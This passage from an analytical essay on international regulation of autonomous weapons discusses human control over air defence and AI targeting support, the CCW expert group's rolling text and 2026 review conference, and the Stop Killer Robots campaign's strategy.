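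Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from farm or construction machinery. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and use it near farmland only at night, when farmers are not out on their vehicles. Requiring a person to control each attack would also rule out missile defences that few people object to. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith and know their weapon's weaknesses, but a careless commander still has control and has used it badly.

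Bode and Watts accept that such limits matter, but they think what the operator can do at the moment of use is decisive, because limits set in advance can fail. The Tornado case supports both sides. On Wood's argument, better criteria, fitted to the missiles Iraq actually had, might have saved the aircraft. But the criteria were wrong, and once the battery was in action, only a crew able to question what the screen showed could have corrected the error. Limits set in advance work best where little changes after launch, so they suit a gun on a warship at sea better than a munition that spends hours above a town.

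The two positions have since moved closer. In 2023 Bode and Watts asked states to limit how long and over how large an area loitering munitions may operate, and to keep direct human assessment of each target. By 2025 Bode wanted states to assign specific tasks to people throughout a system's life, from design onwards. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) takes the same life-cycle approach. The two positions still differ on whether earlier control can replace a person's judgement during the attack.

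### AI decision support

AI decision-support systems help people choose targets by searching large amounts of data for patterns, making predictions or recommending a course of action. They do not fire weapons themselves, so they fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system, but they can affect a decision well before anyone handles a weapon. A commander may carefully examine a proposed target without knowing which other possibilities the software left out.

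Anna Nadibaidze, Bode and Qiaochu Zhang reviewed the development of AI targeting support systems in 2024, and Bode's 2025 paper on emerging norms builds on that review. The best-reported examples are the American Project Maven and the systems used in the Russia-Ukraine and Israel-Hamas wars. People formally make the final decision, but they tend to trust a computer's output over their own reasoning (automation bias) and to prefer acting over waiting. The software also speeds up the process, which leaves less time for judgement. Militaries can use several connected systems at different stages, so an error or omission at one stage can pass into the next. Bode concludes that people risk becoming cogs in a larger system.

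As in air defence, these findings are clearer evidence of how control can weaken than of what militaries consider proper. Bode treats the few well-reported cases as representative because they cover diverse uses, but journalists are more likely to investigate controversial systems than ones that work without incident. The software also has real benefits, because it can find patterns in more data than any staff could read.

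Military doctrine is more direct evidence of what officers think appropriate. A British Ministry of Defence concept note from 2018 proposes dividing tasks between people and machines according to what each does best. This is close to a written procedural norm, and it presents automation as a way to improve human decisions. Bode objects that giving a task to a machine creates new weaknesses in the people who remain, such as poor vigilance, which had contributed to the Patriot incidents. But this is a criticism of the doctrine, which does not say that a cursory check is enough. The way superiors treat an analyst who rejects the software's recommendation would be better evidence. If they reprimanded the analyst for slowing the work down, that would mean quick approval had become the standard.

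## What the two accounts imply for the UN talks and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, closely matches Finnemore and Sikkink's description of a norm entrepreneur. It gave the problem a vivid name, which journalists adopted, and later added the moral argument that autonomous weapons cause "digital dehumanisation". Its platform consists of the CCW and the coalition, which has more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), a co-founder. The Campaign also gained prominent allies. In October 2023, Stop Killer Robots reported, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and the Secretary-General asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

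### Has the norm reached a tipping point?

By November 2017, 22 states had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and by January 2021 the number had risen to 30. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reported that 130 states wanted a legally binding instrument to regulate these weapons. A government can want regulation without wanting a ban, so some of the increase comes from counting support for a weaker demand. The Campaign likewise called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2013, but now seeks a treaty that would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest.

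Counting the states that have committed themselves to a particular text is more informative. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the Campaign's research arm, Automated Decision Research, tracks support for the draft that the Group of Governmental Experts was writing. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

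Votes in the UN General Assembly show broader support but little growth. Every member state has a vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons received 161 votes in favour, 3 against and 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). There were 156 votes in favour in 2025 and, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 in 2026. These resolutions are also easy to support. The 2024 one arranged talks in New York open to all states, but it did not start treaty negotiations.

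Finnemore and Sikkink's first threshold is adoption of a norm by one third of states, or about 65 of the UN's 193 members. Support for a treaty has passed that number, and its rise from 42 states to more than 70 in a year looks like the start of a cascade. But favouring a treaty at a conference is not the same as adopting a norm, and it commits a state to much less than giving up a weapon would. Their second condition, the support of critical states, is further from being met. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported before the November conference that both countries were likely to resist negotiations. The landmine campaign went ahead without the United States but had won over France and Britain. In September 2026 Britain asked only for a new mandate that could "command broad support". Support for a treaty may have reached a tipping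 point, but a norm about how much control people must keep has not, because the states that want a treaty have yet to agree on what it should require.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Group of Governmental Experts discussed the issue for years before it had a text. In 2019 states agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they told the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then worked from a draft, known as the rolling text, that he revised after each round. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

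Reaching consensus required a weaker text. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a machine-generated transcript of the meeting that prepared the review conference (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

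The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide in November whether to begin treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that a large majority was in favour halfway through the conference. Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes how the proposal grew weaker. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night the majority had offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and at about two in the morning it offered a text that left the instrument's legal force open. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. States then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they will have to settle later. As of December 2026, they have an agreed set of elements and a mandate to continue, but no treaty negotiations.

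Neither theory is needed to explain this result, because a state that did not want a treaty used a rule that let it prevent one. The life-cycle model helps explain why the majority kept making concessions, since governments that care about their standing want an agreement that includes everyone. It also suggests leaving the CCW, as the landmine campaigners did when they faced the same obstacle there. The practice-based account is more useful for explaining the content of the text.

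### Weapons already in service

The AutoNorms researchers find that governments at the talks in Geneva ignore existing weapons with autonomous functions, treat them as a separate matter or praise them as best practice. In all three cases, the governments do not examine how much control the operators of those weapons really have.

*Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) compares what China, Russia and the United States said in the talks with the weapons they were developing. Russia wanted existing systems kept out of the discussion and argued that any regulation was premature because autonomous weapons were a phenomenon of the future. Yet its experts kept citing experience with existing systems to show how precise autonomous weapons could be. Russia also said it was committed to human control, but that each state should decide what form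 the control takes.

The United States presented Phalanx and Aegis as models of how people and machines should work together. A 2012 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2018 working paper, the American delegation called "appropriate" a flexible term, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every situation. Bode and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to shape the debate without restricting American weapons programmes.

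China supports a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. Under the definition it proposed in 2018, a weapon would be covered only if it was lethal, acted without human control throughout its task, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. A gun that its crew can switch off would not be covered. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so such a ban would add little. Meanwhile, China was developing loitering munitions that can reportedly find targets themselves. Bode and colleagues attribute its support for a ban mainly to fear of American technology.

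The three governments' motives differ, but none was willing to let the talks judge its current weapons. This supports the claim that existing practice limits what diplomats discuss. It doesn't show that the practice had become a norm for them, because a government may protect a useful weapon without thinking its operators have enough control. The American position is better evidence of a norm, because by calling Phalanx a model, the United States said publicly that the system's level of control is appropriate. But that statement is also the kind of public argument the life-cycle model was designed to explain.

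### What the draft text does with them

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system much as the United States does, and adds that a system still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target. This definition covers an existing weapon, Phalanx in automatic mode. However, the draft also allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" without naming them, so states could exempt air defence later.

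One paragraph refers directly to "existing" systems, which is hard to reconcile with Russia's view that there are none. Under this paragraph, states should review changes that significantly affect how such a system finds and attacks targets, so an unmodified weapon would not need a new review, however weak its operators' control. Other measures, which would apply to both old and new systems, are for states to test their weapons in realistic conditions, train operators to understand what the weapons can and cannot do, and reduce automation bias.

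Several of these measures resemble what Bode and Watts ask for. Training would help with their first condition, that operators understand how the system works, and the draft also calls for systems that people can deactivate in time. But it relies most on the kind of limits Wood defends, which restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It does not require operators to have another source of information to check the machine against, although the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none.

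The central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the language of the American directive and similarly flexible. According to the United Nations, Türkiye put on record in September 2026 that the words about control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia repeated that states should choose the form of control. If each military decides what its context makes appropriate, the meaning of the requirement will come from doctrine and training, as Bode and Huelss would expect. A simpler explanation for the wording is that any text that needs American and Russian consent will use terms those governments can accept. Even if bargaining produced the phrase, militaries will still have to work out in practice what it requires.

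The late deletion of a paragraph from the December draft matters more on the practice-based account than on the norm life-cycle model, because the paragraph would have covered decisions that armed forces and companies make long before anyone uses a weapon. It told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot be used lawfully. In another machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that he removed the paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Legal reviews still cover some of the decisions the paragraph would have covered, but states conduct these reviews themselves.

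### What the Campaign would have to change

Bode and colleagues support a treaty and the Campaign's aim. In their 2023 article, they argue that new legal norms are necessary because practice will otherwise continue to lower the standard of control. But they disagree with campaigners about how to describe the problem and what a treaty has to cover.

Calling a ban "pre-emptive" suggests that the weapons lie in the future, although militaries have operated systems with autonomous targeting functions for decades. The word also helps governments that want no rules, because they can agree that the weapons do not exist yet and conclude that regulation is premature. The Campaign has largely stopped treating the weapons as a future problem. In its August 2026 paper, it states that autonomous weapons are now reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, and gives this as a reason for urgency.

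There is still a case for regulating some weapons before their use becomes routine. States did this in a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China cited as a precedent in 2016. The practice-based account strengthens the case, since a weapon is easier to forbid before armies have trained with it and come to depend on it. But autonomy develops by small steps within weapons that armies already own, so there may be no clear moment before use. The term "pre-emptive" best fits regulation of weapons that choose people as targets without human approval, whose use in war remains disputed. The Campaign wants states to prohibit these anti-personnel systems and says the Geneva group has not addressed the issue.

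A treaty that exempts existing systems could do harm if governments took the exemption to confirm that the operators of those systems have enough control. A manufacturer might then defend a new weapon by showing that it gives its operator as much control as Phalanx does. The Campaign's reasons for accepting Phalanx and Iron Dome in 2020 were specific to those weapons. Campaigners could ask states to write those reasons into any exemption, so that it would not extend to a munition searching for people in a town.

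Bode and colleagues also want attention to design and training, not just treaty text. The Campaign already agrees with much of this. In March 2026 it told the Group of Governmental Experts that the draft's section on reviews, testing and training should become a set of legal requirements (Stop Killer Robots, *Box IV*, 2026). In a separate statement the same week, it welcomed a paragraph whose December version called for understandable interfaces, guidance and training (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The AutoPractices project instead offers a toolkit of practices for strengthening human control. Militaries could adopt these practices without waiting for a treaty, but they would not be obliged to.

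### Objections and other explanations

Leaving existing systems out of a treaty may make agreement possible. Many states depend on automated air defence, and few of them would sign one that put their protection against missiles in doubt. This is a serious objection to banning such systems but a much weaker one to regulating them, because a state can keep its missile defences and still accept duties to train crews properly and report failures. However, a government with a veto may treat even those duties as a threat, and campaigners would then have to choose between a treaty that covers existing systems and one that more states will join.

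Campaigners for the landmine ban overturned decades of military practice within a few years, so established practice evidently does not rule out a new norm, and Bode and Huelss don't claim that it does. But mines were easier to oppose than autonomous weapons. They were a distinct object that an army could remove from its stores, and campaigners could show photographs of the people they had injured. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, often through software, and an outsider who sees the damage from a strike can seldom tell whether a person chose the target.

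In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer attribute the Campaign's difficulties to a strategy borrowed from earlier disarmament campaigns, including those against landmines and blinding lasers, whose cases were unlike its own. They see autonomy as a function rather than a kind of weapon, so they prefer a positive duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They also think campaigners should rely more on human dignity and less on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which better technology might disprove.

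Rosert and Sauer's explanation concerns what campaigners choose to say, whereas Bode and Huelss look at what militaries have already done. The two are compatible. Existing practice could weaken what a duty to keep human control requires, so Rosert and Sauer's advice makes it more important to examine that practice. The Campaign has moved in the direction they recommend by emphasising dehumanisation and meaningful human control. Since it still did not get negotiations in November 2026, strategy cannot be the whole explanation, and the veto would have blocked negotiations even if the campaign had been better.

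### Negotiating elsewhere

Bode and colleagues argued in 2023 that states should negotiate outside the CCW. The General Assembly can start negotiations by a two-thirds majority, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. A group of governments could also start its own process, as Canada did for landmines. Bode and colleagues suggest that states from the Global South could lead, since they were instrumental in the nuclear ban.

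The Campaign has pointed to another procedure under Article 8 of the CCW. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 66 parties that have called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations would be one more than the minimum if they all agreed. But many of them may have meant negotiations that include Russia and the United States, and might not agree to go ahead over those two countries' objections.

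A treaty without the main military powers looks less promising on the practice-based account than on the life-cycle model, because if norms come from what militaries do, the treaty would leave out the states whose practice matters most. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that critics make a similar complaint about the nuclear ban, and answer that a treaty can still stigmatise a weapon and make it politically harder to possess. Their own research suggests that such a treaty could also change practice directly. Many smaller states buy air defence systems and loitering munitions, and if a treaty obliged them to demand better interfaces and proper training, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to provide both. However, buyers who expect an attack might put speed first, as the countries that left the landmine treaty put military need first.
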